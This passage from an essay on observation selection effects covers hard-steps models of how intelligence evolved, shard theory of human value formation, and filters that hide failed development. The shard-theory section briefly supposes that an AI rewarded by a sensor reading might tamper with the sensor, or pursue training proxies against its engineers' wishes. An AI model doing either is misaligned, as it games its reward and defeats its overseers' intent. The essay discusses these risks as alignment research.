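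The upper limit on the number of steps is more informative. On planets where intelligence evolves, the chance of it evolving as early as it did here is (t/T)ⁿ, where t is the time taken, T is the total habitable time and n is the number of steps. With 4.5 billion years behind us and 1.1 billion ahead, this chance is about 21% for seven steps, which is unremarkable, and about three in ten billion for a hundred. Luck hidden by a selection effect could therefore account for a handful of steps in our history, but not for hundreds, unless something other than the Sun usually ends a planet's habitability sooner.

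Shulman and Bostrom also infer from the model that there was probably at most one step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were five steps and the last was the emergence of human intelligence, the chance that another fell within those six million years is about half a percent.

### What the dates can and cannot show

Carter had assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number, but Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, fixed the number and used the dates to estimate how hard each step was. In their four-step version, the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will remain so for another billion years. Life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion,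 and human intelligence roughly now.

To allow for the selection effect, they divided the probability of these dates by the probability that all the steps would fit into the window. The table shows the consequence in a simplified version where all four steps are equally hard. It compares expected times of 100 million years and a trillion years per step with an expected time of one billion years. The SSA column assumes a universe large enough to contain observers in every case.

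| Expected time for each step | Chance that all four fit | Odds relative to one billion years, under SSA | The same odds under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | almost 1 | 1 to 3.4 trillion | 1 to 2.6 trillion |
| 1 billion years | 0.76 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 trillion years | 3 in 100 billion | 1.7 to 1 | 1 to 15 billion |

If each step typically took only 100 million years, we should have arrived much earlier, so we can reject that figure under both SSA and SIA. Under SSA, the dates hardly help us distinguish a billion years from a trillion. The odds would stay at about 1.7 to 1 even if we replaced a trillion with a far larger number, because all very slow steps produce nearly the same dates on the planets where they succeed. SIA also takes into account how likely the steps are to succeed, which rules out very slow ones.

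Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that SIA would reverse their result, but they set it aside because of its preference for crowded universes.

The dates set no upper limit on difficulty, so the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treated every order of magnitude for a step's expected time as equally likely, from a few minutes to 10¹⁹ years. With four steps, this prior gave an 18% probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1% chance of producing intelligence. The dates reduced this to 0.03%. They also reduced the probability that the chance is better than one in 10²⁴, or about one success per observable universe, from 71% to 11%.

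They also calculated how far one would have to restrict the prior to avoid this conclusion. In a three-step version, giving even 10% probability to a better than one in ten chance of intelligence requires assuming that no step has an expected time above about 40 billion years. They consider such a limit unrealistic, because an event that needs a particular combination of many unlikely elements could take almost any length of time. Any limit is hard to defend, including one just above the age of the universe, and the probability of extreme rarity depends on which one we choose. If each step had a constant chance of occurring over time, the dates are good evidence that the steps were not quick, but weak evidence of how slow they were.

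Astronomers could test some of the model's predictions. Red dwarf stars can last a trillion years, about 200 times as long as Earth's habitable window. The chance of completing n hard steps grows as tⁿ, so planets around red dwarfs should be 40,000 times as likely to complete two hard steps, and over a billion times as likely to complete four. Red dwarfs are also far more common than stars like the Sun. If life there had the same prospects per year as life here, almost all observers would live near red dwarfs. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that something makes these planets much less suitable for complex life, perhaps stellar flares. If astronomers found that the planets were suitable, that would count against the model, at least for anyone who accepts reasoning from the assumption that we are typical observers.

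The result also concerns the path that life took on Earth. According to a letter in Inference, the reviewer Charles Lineweaver accepted the low estimate for Earth but saw no good reason to think that other planets go through the same transitions. The astronomer Carl Sagan had earlier argued that many individually unlikely paths to intelligence could add up to a likely outcome. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if a much easier path existed, most observers would have evolved through it, and we would expect to see it in our own history. This reply again relies on SSA, with a reference class that includes observers from all the paths.

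### Whether the steps were hard

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues argue that five popular candidates for improbable "hard steps" might each have been probable: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotic cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which biologists usually take as a sign that it was improbable.

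Some events may have happened several times without leaving evidence. For example, biologists long believed that the ancestors of plants and algae were the only eukaryotes to turn a captured bacterium directly into a permanent organ of photosynthesis. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have recognised it as a second origin.

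In other cases, the first success may have prevented a second. Established organisms take the food and space that a newcomer would need, or they change the environment. For instance, photosynthesis added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Mills and colleagues borrow the phrase "pulling up the ladder" for this.

Mills and colleagues also offer the reason for delay that Carter could not think of. Large animals need plenty of oxygen, and the atmosphere had too little until late in the Earth's history. If other steps also had to wait for the right environment, intelligence may have appeared late because the planet became suitable for it late. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-step model, not a refutation of it.

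Defenders of hard steps had already considered oxygen. In 2007 Carter treated its rise as a consequence of evolution, and so as part of a hard step. He added that if the rise had a purely physical cause, the suitable period might have begun less than a billion years ago and have about a billion years left, which would restore his original estimate of one or two steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version in which the last two transitions couldn't happen until there was enough oxygen, and intelligence also couldn't evolve until vertebrates lived on land. This made quick transitions more plausible, but the probability that intelligence had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving was still over 60%. Under their prior for two steps, that probability was already about a third.

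Mills and colleagues seem right that slow environmental change on Earth could explain our late arrival without hard steps. Their account still leaves a smaller coincidence, since the atmosphere had to become suitable before the Sun made the Earth too hot, and on planets where it didn't, nobody is there to notice. But geological change often takes hundreds of millions of years, so this is less puzzling than a coincidence involving a timescale that might have been anything from minutes to trillions of years. The best further support for their account would be independent evidence that each step followed soon after the environment allowed it.

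The spacing of the candidate steps doesn't settle whether the hard-step model is right. Mills and colleagues find that the gaps average 0.84 billion years and that the longest is only two or three times the shortest. They accept that this fits the model, but the gaps are more regular than the model would usually produce, since random points tend to leave some very short gaps and some very long ones. When researchers choose candidates partly because they are evenly spaced, the even spacing can't also confirm the model.

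### Octopuses, crows and second origins

Some traits are easier to learn from because our existence did not depend on them. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely: animals with echolocation live on 1% of planets with observers like us, or they live on 100% of them. Since we would be here with or without bats, finding that bats echolocate favours the second hypothesis by 100 to 1, even under SSA.

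The abilities of octopuses and crows are evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck. Our ancestors had to become good at solving problems for us to exist, but octopuses and crows did not. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and resembled a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nonetheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools. Without any training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

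We can't use this evidence to judge how likely the features and conditions shared by the lineages were. They all inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, a worm, and our own evolution depended on it too. Such an inheritance can matter a lot. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many groups, but they all rely on light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which were already present in the common ancestor. The worm may similarly have had some obscure feature that was extremely unlikely to evolve but later made large brains possible. The Earth may also have been unusually favourable to both octopuses and humans.

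Observation selection limits what we can infer from a trait's evolution only to the extent that observers needed the trait. They needed each essential step to happen at least once, early enough, in their own ancestry or in organisms on which their ancestors depended, but they did not need it to happen again. Suppose a step could have recurred during the billion years after it first occurred. The chance of a second occurrence is 63% if the step's expected time is a billion years, and 0.1% if it is a trillion years. Finding a second origin would therefore favour the shorter expected time by about 630 to 1, even if the first origin was essential to us. Multicellular life seems to have originated more than 40 times, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that it was not an astronomically rare step.

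Failing to find a second origin is much weaker evidence. In the same example, it favours the harder step by only 2.7 to 1, and by less if traces of other origins disappear or the first origin prevents later ones.

This matters most for the stage between a crow's intelligence and ours. Shulman's slides list three possibilities that animal intelligence leaves open under SSA: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the last stage from crows, octopuses or chimpanzees may be a hard step, or the common ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to build on. The absence of other living species at our level may not favour a hard last stage, because humans have driven many species to extinction and occupy the niche that a rival toolmaker would need. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may even have evolved several times among our close relatives, with only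 our species surviving. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from doing so, its members will find themselves alone whether the last stage is easy or hard.

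## What has human value formation been taken to show?

We know of only one planet where intelligence evolved, but we can study how billions of people came to care about things as children. In July 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who work on AI safety, argued that researchers had neglected this evidence, in the first of a series of online essays, *Shard Theory*, by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022).

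Some people care about diamonds, and many more care about dogs. They care about the stone or the animal itself, as well as the sensations it gives them. Some mechanism caused them to care, even if nobody yet knows what it is, but a mechanism that someone has only imagined may not work in any mind. Turner and Pope conclude that anyone who wants to know how a mind can come to care about real objects should start with the minds that already do.

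They wanted to apply the answer to AI. Engineers who reward an AI for a sensor reading would like it to care about the thing the sensor measures, because otherwise it might tamper with the sensor. A well-known exercise is to work out how to build a machine that turns as much matter as possible into diamond, which is conveniently defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Some earlier attempts began with idealised programs, and Turner thought there was little evidence for starting there.

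The first step of the argument is sound. If one person cares about a dog, then some process can produce such caring. This doesn't show whether anyone can understand the process or how often it succeeds. Estimating how often it succeeds also requires considering which cases we get to see. One critic compared the argument to announcing that nuclear forces hold a lot of energy, which is true but useless until somebody finds a way to extract it. Turner accepts that people may be too complicated to learn from, but he thinks the evidence for this is weak and that researchers should try again after each major advance.

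Another critic doubted that anybody cares about diamonds as such, since clever marketing made them a symbol of wealth. Turner replied that he is weakly attracted to owning diamonds and never claimed the attraction was inborn. The argument works equally well with dogs. But the objection shows that "caring about diamonds" can mean several things. Someone who wants a diamond because the neighbours will admire it might be happy with a good fake, and explaining that desire would not explain how people come to care about the stone itself.

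A more serious worry is that people may be kind to each other mainly because they have roughly equal power. If so, the process might not produce kindness in a much more powerful mind. Defenders of the argument point to loving parents and to people who care deeply about animals. They also note that the principles of bird flight apply to aircraft that can lift a ton, though no bird can. The examples of parents and animal lovers show that kindness doesn't always require equal power, but it is conjecture that the process would still work in a far more powerful mind.

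### Crude rewards and learned values

Shard theory is Turner and Pope's account of how human values form. They propose that some brain circuits are inborn and respond to simple things such as sugar or pain, while most others start out largely random. These other circuits learn to predict what the senses will detect next. They also learn by reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen whatever thoughts and actions led to them.

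Suppose a small child strokes a dog and enjoys its warm fur. The reward makes the child more likely to reach for the dog next time. As the child learns to recognise dogs, remember them and predict what they will do, further rewards strengthen thoughts about the dog as well as movements towards it. Eventually the child makes plans for the dog's sake, such as saving it some food, even though no inborn circuit responds to dogs.

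A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those in which it formed. A person's values therefore depend on context: someone who would never lie to a friend may not think about honesty when filling in an insurance claim. Turner and Pope think most shards pursue goals only in the sense that a thermostat or a bacterium does, and they do not picture shards as little people inside the head.

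In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said that values affect decisions by influencing which plans come to mind and by ranking those plans. For example, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building thinks first of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although both would remove her from the building. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that habit and convenience also affect which plans we think of. Pope answered that we mostly reserve the word "values" for tendencies that other people encourage and that we endorse ourselves. A programmer might happily take a pill that changed which programming language they were best at, but would not want one that made them a worse person.

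Conditioning experiments show that animals and people learn from rewards, and that what they learn is often tied to the setting. Moral and political commitments may grow in the same way, but this is a conjecture. In the essay *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compares shard theory with psychology and neuroscience, and finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning. However, the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make the learning of values less local than it suggests.

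The claim about random beginnings also needs qualification. Turner says shard theory largely inherits its picture of the brain from Steven Byrnes. Byrnes thinks genes specify most or all of the large-scale wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. This wiring makes each region better at learning certain kinds of patterns, but the region still has to learn them. Byrnes would not call the inborn rewards crude. He guesses that describing them would take thousands of lines of computer code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. He points out that people have about 25,000 genes and roughly 100 trillion connections between brain cells. These counts make it implausible that genes specify each connection separately, but they don't show how much is learned, since a short set of instructions can build an elaborate structure.

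### Can genes detect a thought?

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner (2022) asks how genes could make people afraid of death. The most direct way would be to build a circuit that responds to the thought of death with fear. Genes would then have to specify which brain cells the circuit connects to. Children have to learn the concept of death, and the cells that come to store it depend on each child's experience and on random details of that child's brain. Even the general area that processes language varies from person to person. Genes can't specify the connection in advance if no fixed set of cells represents death in everybody.

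Turner infers that genes do not directly produce a fear of death. By the same reasoning, they can't build a circuit that detects when people are thinking about their families, cheating on a partner or judging that someone has higher status. Sensory nerve cells, however, lie in predictable places, so genes could, for example, connect a circuit to cells in the retina that produces a reward at the sight of a cute face. Turner therefore expects people to be born with fairly simple circuits and the general settings of the learning process, and more abstract values to develop from these. He accepts that genes influence every adult concept indirectly.

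One possible objection to the argument is that a concept could form in roughly the same place relative to other concepts in everyone's brain, so a circuit could find it there. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit that relied on the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in their brains, yet blind people care about others. Either there is no such circuit or it isn't an important reason why people care about each other.

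This is a good argument against a circuit that relies on location, but a circuit might instead find a concept by its activity. For example, genes could encode a rough template of a tree, and the brain could later connect the circuit to whichever cells responded most strongly to things that fit the template. Turner admits that evolution might have found some such method, but he considers it unlikely. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he raised his personal estimate of the probability that genes have access to several interesting mental events from 4% to 8%. He then lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s dispute about why chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz had called pecking innate, but Daniel Lehrman cited evidence that it develops from movements chicks make inside the egg. This dispute provides little support for lowering the estimate, because pecking is a movement and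 Turner's argument is about learned concepts.

In a review, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit criticised the essay for overlooking how the brain evolved. Evolution produced circuits for controlling the body long before the cortex, and the cortex receives signals from them about the body's internal state. Kulveit argues that the cortex learns its concepts partly by predicting these signals, so the concepts are linked to the older circuits from the start. Just imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off a bodily fear response. Turner asked for evidence that this gives genes access to abstract concepts.

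Kulveit's example doesn't answer that question, since someone who has learned what weapons do could have learned the fear response too. But the two accounts differ less than they seem to, because in both, genes provide the bodily response and learning connects a concept to it. Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI and the brain, thinks people learn the general fear of death. In his view, they acquire the concept from their culture and immediately find it terrifying, because a dead person can no longer do anything. He lists heights among the few dangers that people fear innately. Byrnes also doubts that people are born with a fear of death, and thinks any inherited tendency towards it would probably have to work through learning.

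### Miller's objection from heritability

In October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory was close to a "blank slate" theory, which attributes most of our values to upbringing and culture. He relied mainly on studies of heritability, the share of a trait's variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences.

Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing twins. Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. In the usual model, which *Heritability*, an introduction by Byrnes, discusses along with its limitations, A is the share of variation due to genes and C is the share due to the family environment that twins have in common. The expected correlations between twins are then

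identical twins: A + C

fraternal twins: A/2 + C

so A is twice the difference between the two correlations. If identical twins' political views had a correlation of 0.5 and fraternal twins' views a correlation of 0.3, A would be 0.4 and C would be 0.1. The remaining 0.5 would come from experiences the twins did not share and from errors of measurement. (These correlations are invented.) The calculation assumes, among other things, that families and other people do not treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect the trait.

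Miller cited the following estimates.

| Trait | Heritability |
|---|---|
| Average of 17,804 human traits in twin studies | 0.49 |
| Political values | about 0.40 |
| Five main personality traits | about 0.40 |
| Intelligence in infancy | about 0.20 |
| Intelligence in adulthood | about 0.80 |
| Average for animal behaviour, from 476 estimates | 0.24 |

The first figure comes from a 2015 analysis of 2,748 papers, which also found that the shared family environment typically had a negligible effect. Miller added that moral and religious values are heritable, and that genes influence the structure of the whole brain, including the cortex. He thought the rise in the heritability of intelligence with age was especially hard to reconcile with shard theory. If genes supplied only some simple rewards at birth and experience shaped everything else, he expected genetic influence to decline as people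 grew up.

Unlike most claims in this debate, these figures are measurements, but they measure differences between people. Moore and Shenk (2016) stress that heritability has no bearing on the causes of any one person's development. For example, most variation in the number of people's fingers comes from accidents, so its heritability is low, even though genes are essential to the growth of a hand. A trait can also be heritable without any gene specifically for it. Miller himself worked on a 2012 study of the heritability of talking and texting on mobile phones, which are too recent for a circuit for texting to have evolved.

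Pope replied that he had always assumed genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. Shard theory concerns how genes exert their influence, and he thought it ruled out only extreme genetic determinism. Genes might affect how strongly a person responds to different rewards or how quickly parts of the brain learn. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable although our ancestors were hardly selected for doing mathematics.

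Byrnes also accepts both sets of claims. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he says that genes predict personality to a significant degree and that parenting mostly doesn't affect it, at least outside cases such as serious abuse. He also holds that people learn their goals and preferences during their lives. To explain why heritability can rise with age, he imagines a girl whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. If she never hears these ideas in a sheltered childhood, she will not be an authoritarian child. As an adult she meets more people and reads more widely, so she is more likely to find them and be persuaded. Byrnes adds that inborn rewards also change as people mature, for instance at puberty.

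Miller's figures therefore limit what supporters of shard theory can say about experience, but they don't refute the theory. If growing up in the same home hardly makes children more alike, ordinary differences between homes can't explain much of the difference in people's values. Supporters have to appeal to experiences that siblings don't share, or suggest, as Byrnes does, that people with similar inborn rewards tend to end up with similar ways of living. That suggestion is plausible, but twin studies alone don't test it against other ways genes might shape values.

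Miller also thought that Turner's argument about genes proved too much. Genes build an adult spine or retina without inspecting one, so he saw no reason why they should need to locate an adult's concept of death. This misses the point, because a spine can develop without connecting to anything the person learns, whereas a circuit that detects thoughts of death must connect to a concept that doesn't exist until the person learns it.

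His broader point was that animals reliably evolve ways of dealing with predators, mates and offspring, so the details of brain development evidently don't constrain evolution very much. Jumping spiders, for instance, have extra eyes that detect predators behind them. Turner replied that biologists might not notice such a constraint even if it existed. He imagined frogs that learn to recognise a dangerous underwater current. If the current leaves no sign that an inborn circuit could detect, evolution may be unable to make the frogs fear it directly, but a biologist would see only the many other dangers they had adapted to. This invented example doesn't show that the constraint exists, but it does show that a list of successful adaptations is poor evidence against it.

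### Evolution and reproductive success

Other writers on AI draw a more pessimistic lesson from the same history. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but the people it produced want friendship, food, sex and many other things. In the past, acting on those desires usually led to surviving children. With contraception, people can have sex without having children, and many choose to. Evolution has no aims, so it missed a target only in the sense that people did not come to want the property it selected for.

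The argument then compares evolution with the training of an AI. If engineers keep adjusting a system to do well by some measure, the system may come to pursue things that only accompanied success during training. When circumstances change, it may pursue them at the expense of what the engineers wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of this view, sees human values as an unpredictable result of selection for reproductive success. Turner takes this to mean that if evolution started again under slightly different conditions, it would probably produce intelligent creatures with very different values.

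The difference between reproductive success and what people want is easy to observe. The claim about starting evolution again is a conjecture, since we have no second intelligent species to compare our values with. Turner has doubts about it, but his main reply is that it wouldn't matter much even if it were true, because nobody plans to build an AI by repeating evolution.

Pope prefers evidence from individual learning because evolution and learning change different things. Natural selection changed which genes became common, and those genes affected how brains learn and what they find rewarding, but it never adjusted the values of a living person. Learning changes a person's brain, connection by connection, in response to what happens to them, and Pope thinks the training of modern AI systems is much more like this. In his interview on AXRP, he said that brains and AI systems both acquire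 most of their abilities by predicting their input, whether sensory data or text, and that rewards then steer those abilities. This general resemblance doesn't show that the two would form similar values, especially since an AI system need not have anything like human reward circuits or a human childhood.

Pope compares the choice of method to copying a painting. A photograph records the colours more accurately than a copyist could, but it leaves out the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. A copyist who works with paint will reproduce some of these features without thinking about them. Pope believes that human values also have important features nobody has identified, and that an AI is more likely to acquire them if its values form in the way ours do. Filan pointed out that a camera gives much finer control over the features one can measure, and Pope agreed that the comparison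 fails on this point. The comparison is also weak because a copyist knows to use paint and a brush, whereas nobody knows which parts of human development matter for values. Someone who tried to repeat that development could leave out an essential part without realising it.

Critics have also objected that people are kind because kindness helped their ancestors reproduce, and that no such pressure will act on machines. Pope and Turner answer that this explains why the process exists but not how it works. The Wright brothers learned from birds without evolving them again. That is a fair reply, but if human kindness depends on inborn rewards that evolution adjusted over a very long time, engineers would have to identify those rewards before they could learn much from how people respond to them.

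Evidence from individual learning doesn't remove the pessimists' worry either, because people don't simply learn to want whatever activates their reward circuits. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them intense pleasure if it also killed someone they loved. Turner and Pope find this encouraging, since it shows that learning can make someone care about another person more than about reward. A pessimist could see the same refusal as another case of a process reinforcing one thing and producing a creature that wants something else.

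## Why are failed forms of value formation missing from what we see?

Turner and Pope want to learn from people who care about dogs, friends and their own children. All of these people reached adulthood in societies that held together, and they belong to a species that can ask where its values come from. Each of these conditions could hide cases in which value formation went wrong. Our language could hide them too, because we tend to call whatever values people ended up with "human values".

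This division into four filters is a proposal, not an established classification, and the debate over shard theory doesn't usually make it. The deaths of children and the collapse of groups are ordinary causes, and an outside observer would see the same gaps that we do. The need for a species that reflects is anthropic, and the choice of label is a matter of definition.

Here, value formation fails when a person doesn't come to care about something that nearly everyone cares about, such as food, their own safety or other people.

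### Children who would not have grown up

A child who got no pleasure from eating, felt no distress at pain and didn't mind being left alone would probably die young without constant care. Someone who later surveyed adults would therefore find nobody like that. This is a viability filter, like the one that removes babies whose hearts fail to form.

Suppose that a fraction f of all developments fail, that a fraction r of the failures reach adulthood, and that all the successes do. Out of N children, (1 − f)N successes and frN failures grow up. The share of failures among adults is therefore

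fr / (1 − f + fr)

The table gives this share for several values of f and r.

| Developments that fail (f) | All failures grow up (r = 1) | Half grow up (r = 0.5) | One in twenty grows up (r = 0.05) | None grow up (r = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 11% | 1.2% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 4.8% | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 31% | 0 |

The calculation is simpler with odds. The odds that a child's development fails are f/(1 − f), and the odds among adults are r times as large. A survey of adults reveals only this product. If 1.2% of adults are failures, the cause could be a failure rate of 20% with one failure in twenty growing up, or a rate of 50% with one in eighty growing up. Wald had the same problem with areas where the returning planes had no holes. To estimate f, we need to know r from some other source. (If some successes also die young, r stands for the survival rate of failures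 divided by that of successes.)

Suppose someone surveys a hundred adults and finds no failures. If one failure in twenty grows up, the chance of this result is 29% if the failure rate is 20%, and 0.8% if it is 50%, so the result favours the lower rate by 38 to 1. If only one failure in a thousand grows up, the same result favours the lower rate by just 1.08 to 1, though finding no failures among ten thousand adults would raise the ratio to about 1,800 to 1. If no failures grow up, the ratio is 1 to 1 however many adults are surveyed.

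The value of r depends on what has gone wrong. Someone who doesn't care about strangers is about as likely to grow up as anyone else, so r is close to 1 and a survey of adults will show roughly how common this indifference is. For complete indifference to food, r is close to zero. A single figure for "failed values" would combine failures we often see with others we would rarely see.

A doctor from another planet who surveyed adults would get the same results as a human doctor, because the missing children would have died whether or not she came. Neither doctor needs a premise about their own existence to explain why those children are missing. Both could also find such cases by examining infants.

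### Losses before birth

Embryo loss shows how much a filter can remove without anyone noticing. The first outward sign of pregnancy is a missed period, about two weeks after fertilisation, so a woman who loses an embryo before then usually doesn't know it existed. Some of these losses show up in tests for human chorionic gonadotrophin (hCG), a hormone the embryo produces as it begins to implant in the womb, about a week after fertilisation. *Estimating limits for natural human embryo mortality* (Jarvis, 2016) reanalysed three studies that measured this hormone daily in women trying to conceive. About a third of the embryos the tests detected died before birth.

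The tests cannot detect an embryo that dies before implantation, so Jarvis estimated limits for these losses indirectly. In the largest study, normally fertile women had a 46% chance of a positive test in each menstrual cycle. Jarvis assumed that sperm and egg met in 80% of cycles, which means the probability that the egg was then fertilised and the embryo survived to implantation was 0.462 / 0.8, or about 0.58. The number of positive tests would be the same if fertilisation succeeded 90% of the time and about 36% of embryos died before implantation, or if fertilisation succeeded about 64% of the time and only 10% died. Adding the later deaths gives a total loss of between 41% and 58% for this study, and Jarvis proposes 40% to 60% as a plausible general range.

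The studies also had a selection effect. Women left when they became pregnant, so a growing share of those who remained had trouble conceiving. For one study, Jarvis estimated that 28% of the women were sub-fertile at the start. Their chance of a recognised pregnancy was about 6% per cycle, compared with 34% for the others. If women left only because they had become pregnant, about three quarters of those still trying after six cycles would be sub-fertile. Anyone who treated the whole group as normally fertile would find fewer pregnancies than expected and might wrongly attribute the shortfall to embryos dying.

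People can exaggerate a hidden loss as easily as they can overlook it. *Early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction* (Jarvis, 2017) criticises a widely cited 1975 calculation by Roberts and Lowe that 78% of embryos die before birth. Roberts and Lowe estimated how many eggs were fertilised in 1971 among married women in their twenties in England and Wales, and compared this with the number of births. But they had to guess several inputs, including how often these women had unprotected sex. When Jarvis lowered four of the guesses by a quarter and lengthened the assumed menstrual cycle by about a tenth, the estimated loss fell to 22%. The opposite changes raised it to 92%.

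Jarvis (2020) reports in *Misjudging early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction* that an English judge gave a similar figure in 2002, stating that not much more than a quarter of fertilised eggs reach implantation. Jarvis's range for losses at this stage implies that 60% to 90% reach implantation.

Only the American doctors Arthur Hertig and John Rock have observed the fate of naturally conceived embryos directly from fertilisation. From 1938, they recruited 210 women awaiting gynaecological surgery, and Hertig examined the wombs and fallopian tubes that surgeons removed. Over fifteen years he found 34 embryos up to 17 days old, of which 10 were abnormal. This is evidence of cases that selection usually hides, but Jarvis considers the estimates Hertig drew from it highly imprecise.

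These figures show how strong an unnoticed filter can be, but they don't give a value of f for failures of value formation, because an embryo that dies in its first weeks has not begun to care about anything.

### People who have fewer children

A viability filter can also act on adults who have fewer children than others. We can still observe these adults, but fewer people inherit their genes. In *Fecundity of Patients With Schizophrenia, Autism, Bipolar Disorder, Depression, Anorexia Nervosa*, Power, Kyaga and colleagues (2013) measured this filter in about 2.36 million people born in Sweden between 1950 and 1970. They used hospital records to identify people with six diagnoses, then compared these people's number of children with the average for their sex, adjusting for year of birth and parents' education. A fertility ratio of 0.5 means half as many children as that average.

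| Diagnosis | Fertility ratio, men | Fertility ratio, women |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Autism | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Anorexia nervosa | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Substance abuse | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Depression | 0.93 | no significant difference |

*Fertility of first-degree relatives of patients with schizophrenia* (Svensson, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 2007) found similar ratios for schizophrenia, 0.29 for men and 0.48 for women. Results for depression are less consistent. *Fertility among Norwegian Women and Men with Mental Disorders* cites some studies that found lower fertility mainly or only among men, and some smaller ones that found no reduction.

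Power and colleagues caution that medication and time in hospital may have reduced the number of children patients had. Sweden also sterilised some people with psychiatric disorders until the 1970s, sometimes by force, though most of them were women and the reduction in fertility is larger among men. They add that the number of grandchildren would be a better measure of long-term reproductive success. In a much smaller group of Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, people with schizophrenia had about half as many grandchildren as the general population, so the reduction seems to persist for at least two generations.

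Schizophrenia nonetheless affected 0.8% of the people in the large study. Power and colleagues estimated that patients and their siblings together had so few children that their families' share of the population would fall by about a quarter in the next generation. If a set of genetic variants declined by a quarter in every generation and nothing replaced them, only about 6% would remain after ten generations. Power and colleagues suggest that new mutations may keep replacing the variants that selection removes. This would fit the higher rate of schizophrenia among the children of older fathers, who pass on more new mutations. Common variants may also persist because each has too small an effect for selection to remove it.

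So a condition can remain fairly common under strong selection if new cases keep arising. A condition can also reduce a person's fertility without making the genes involved less common. Men with depression had slightly fewer children than average, but the siblings of people with depression had slightly more, which made up for the difference. Power and colleagues think the same genes may harm some people and benefit others, although siblings may instead share something in their environment that affects both depression and family size.

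These are medical diagnoses, and someone who has one may care about the same things as anyone else. The ratios are useful because researchers have measured them, whereas nobody has comparable figures for people who fail to develop ordinary values. The ratios also don't depend on who calculates them, so a visiting doctor using the same registers would get the same results.

### Animals that learned to want the wrong things

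Over many generations, a viability filter also affects what animals find rewarding. In 1991, the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that lived among predators, food and obstacles. Each creature had one network that controlled its actions and another that rated its situation as good or bad. Its genes fixed the rating network but set only the starting point of the action network, which the creature then adjusted by learning from the ratings. A creature whose rating network rated the sight of a predator as good would get better at running towards predators until one ate it. Selection eventually left creatures whose ratings helped them survive.

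Animals have undergone similar selection for about 540 million years, since complex nervous systems became common, and most animals alive today want things that help them survive and reproduce. An outside observer would see this too, just as Ackley and Littman could watch every failure in their simulation without depending on the creatures' success.

The vast number of animals that died during evolution is only weak evidence that good reward circuits are hard to find. Natural selection works by trial and error, so we should expect many failures whether the problem is easy or hard, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1. The fraction of new reward circuits that failed would be much better evidence, but we cannot recover it from the animals that remain.

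### Groups that fell apart

A person can grow up healthy but with values that make them impossible to live with. If enough members of a group are like this, they may steal from each other, refuse to share food or fail to defend themselves together. The group may then split up, starve or lose its land to neighbours who cooperate better. Anyone who studies the surviving societies will find that most of their members care at least a little about each other.

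Even a weak filter like this has a large effect over time. Suppose there are equal numbers of cooperative and hostile groups, and in each generation 90% of the cooperative groups and 50% of the hostile ones hold together. After ten generations, cooperative groups will outnumber hostile groups by about 357 to 1, unless new hostile groups form. Someone who saw only the result might conclude that hostile groups had hardly ever existed.

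This too is ordinary selection. An anthropologist from another planet would find the same shortage of hostile societies, and she might find abandoned villages or signs of violence in old graves. She could still have discovered the collapse if every group on Earth had failed. But when only some groups collapse, people can survive to study the rest, and they can account for the missing groups without anthropic reasoning.

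A group can disappear while its members survive. When a village breaks up, its members may join other villages and bring their values with them. Groups can also change without disappearing. Strong people who know they could fall ill have a reason to support rules that protect the weak, and a group that adopts such rules may last even though it started out hostile. A historian who finds a peaceful society cannot tell from this alone whether it was always peaceful, changed its ways or replaced a more violent one.

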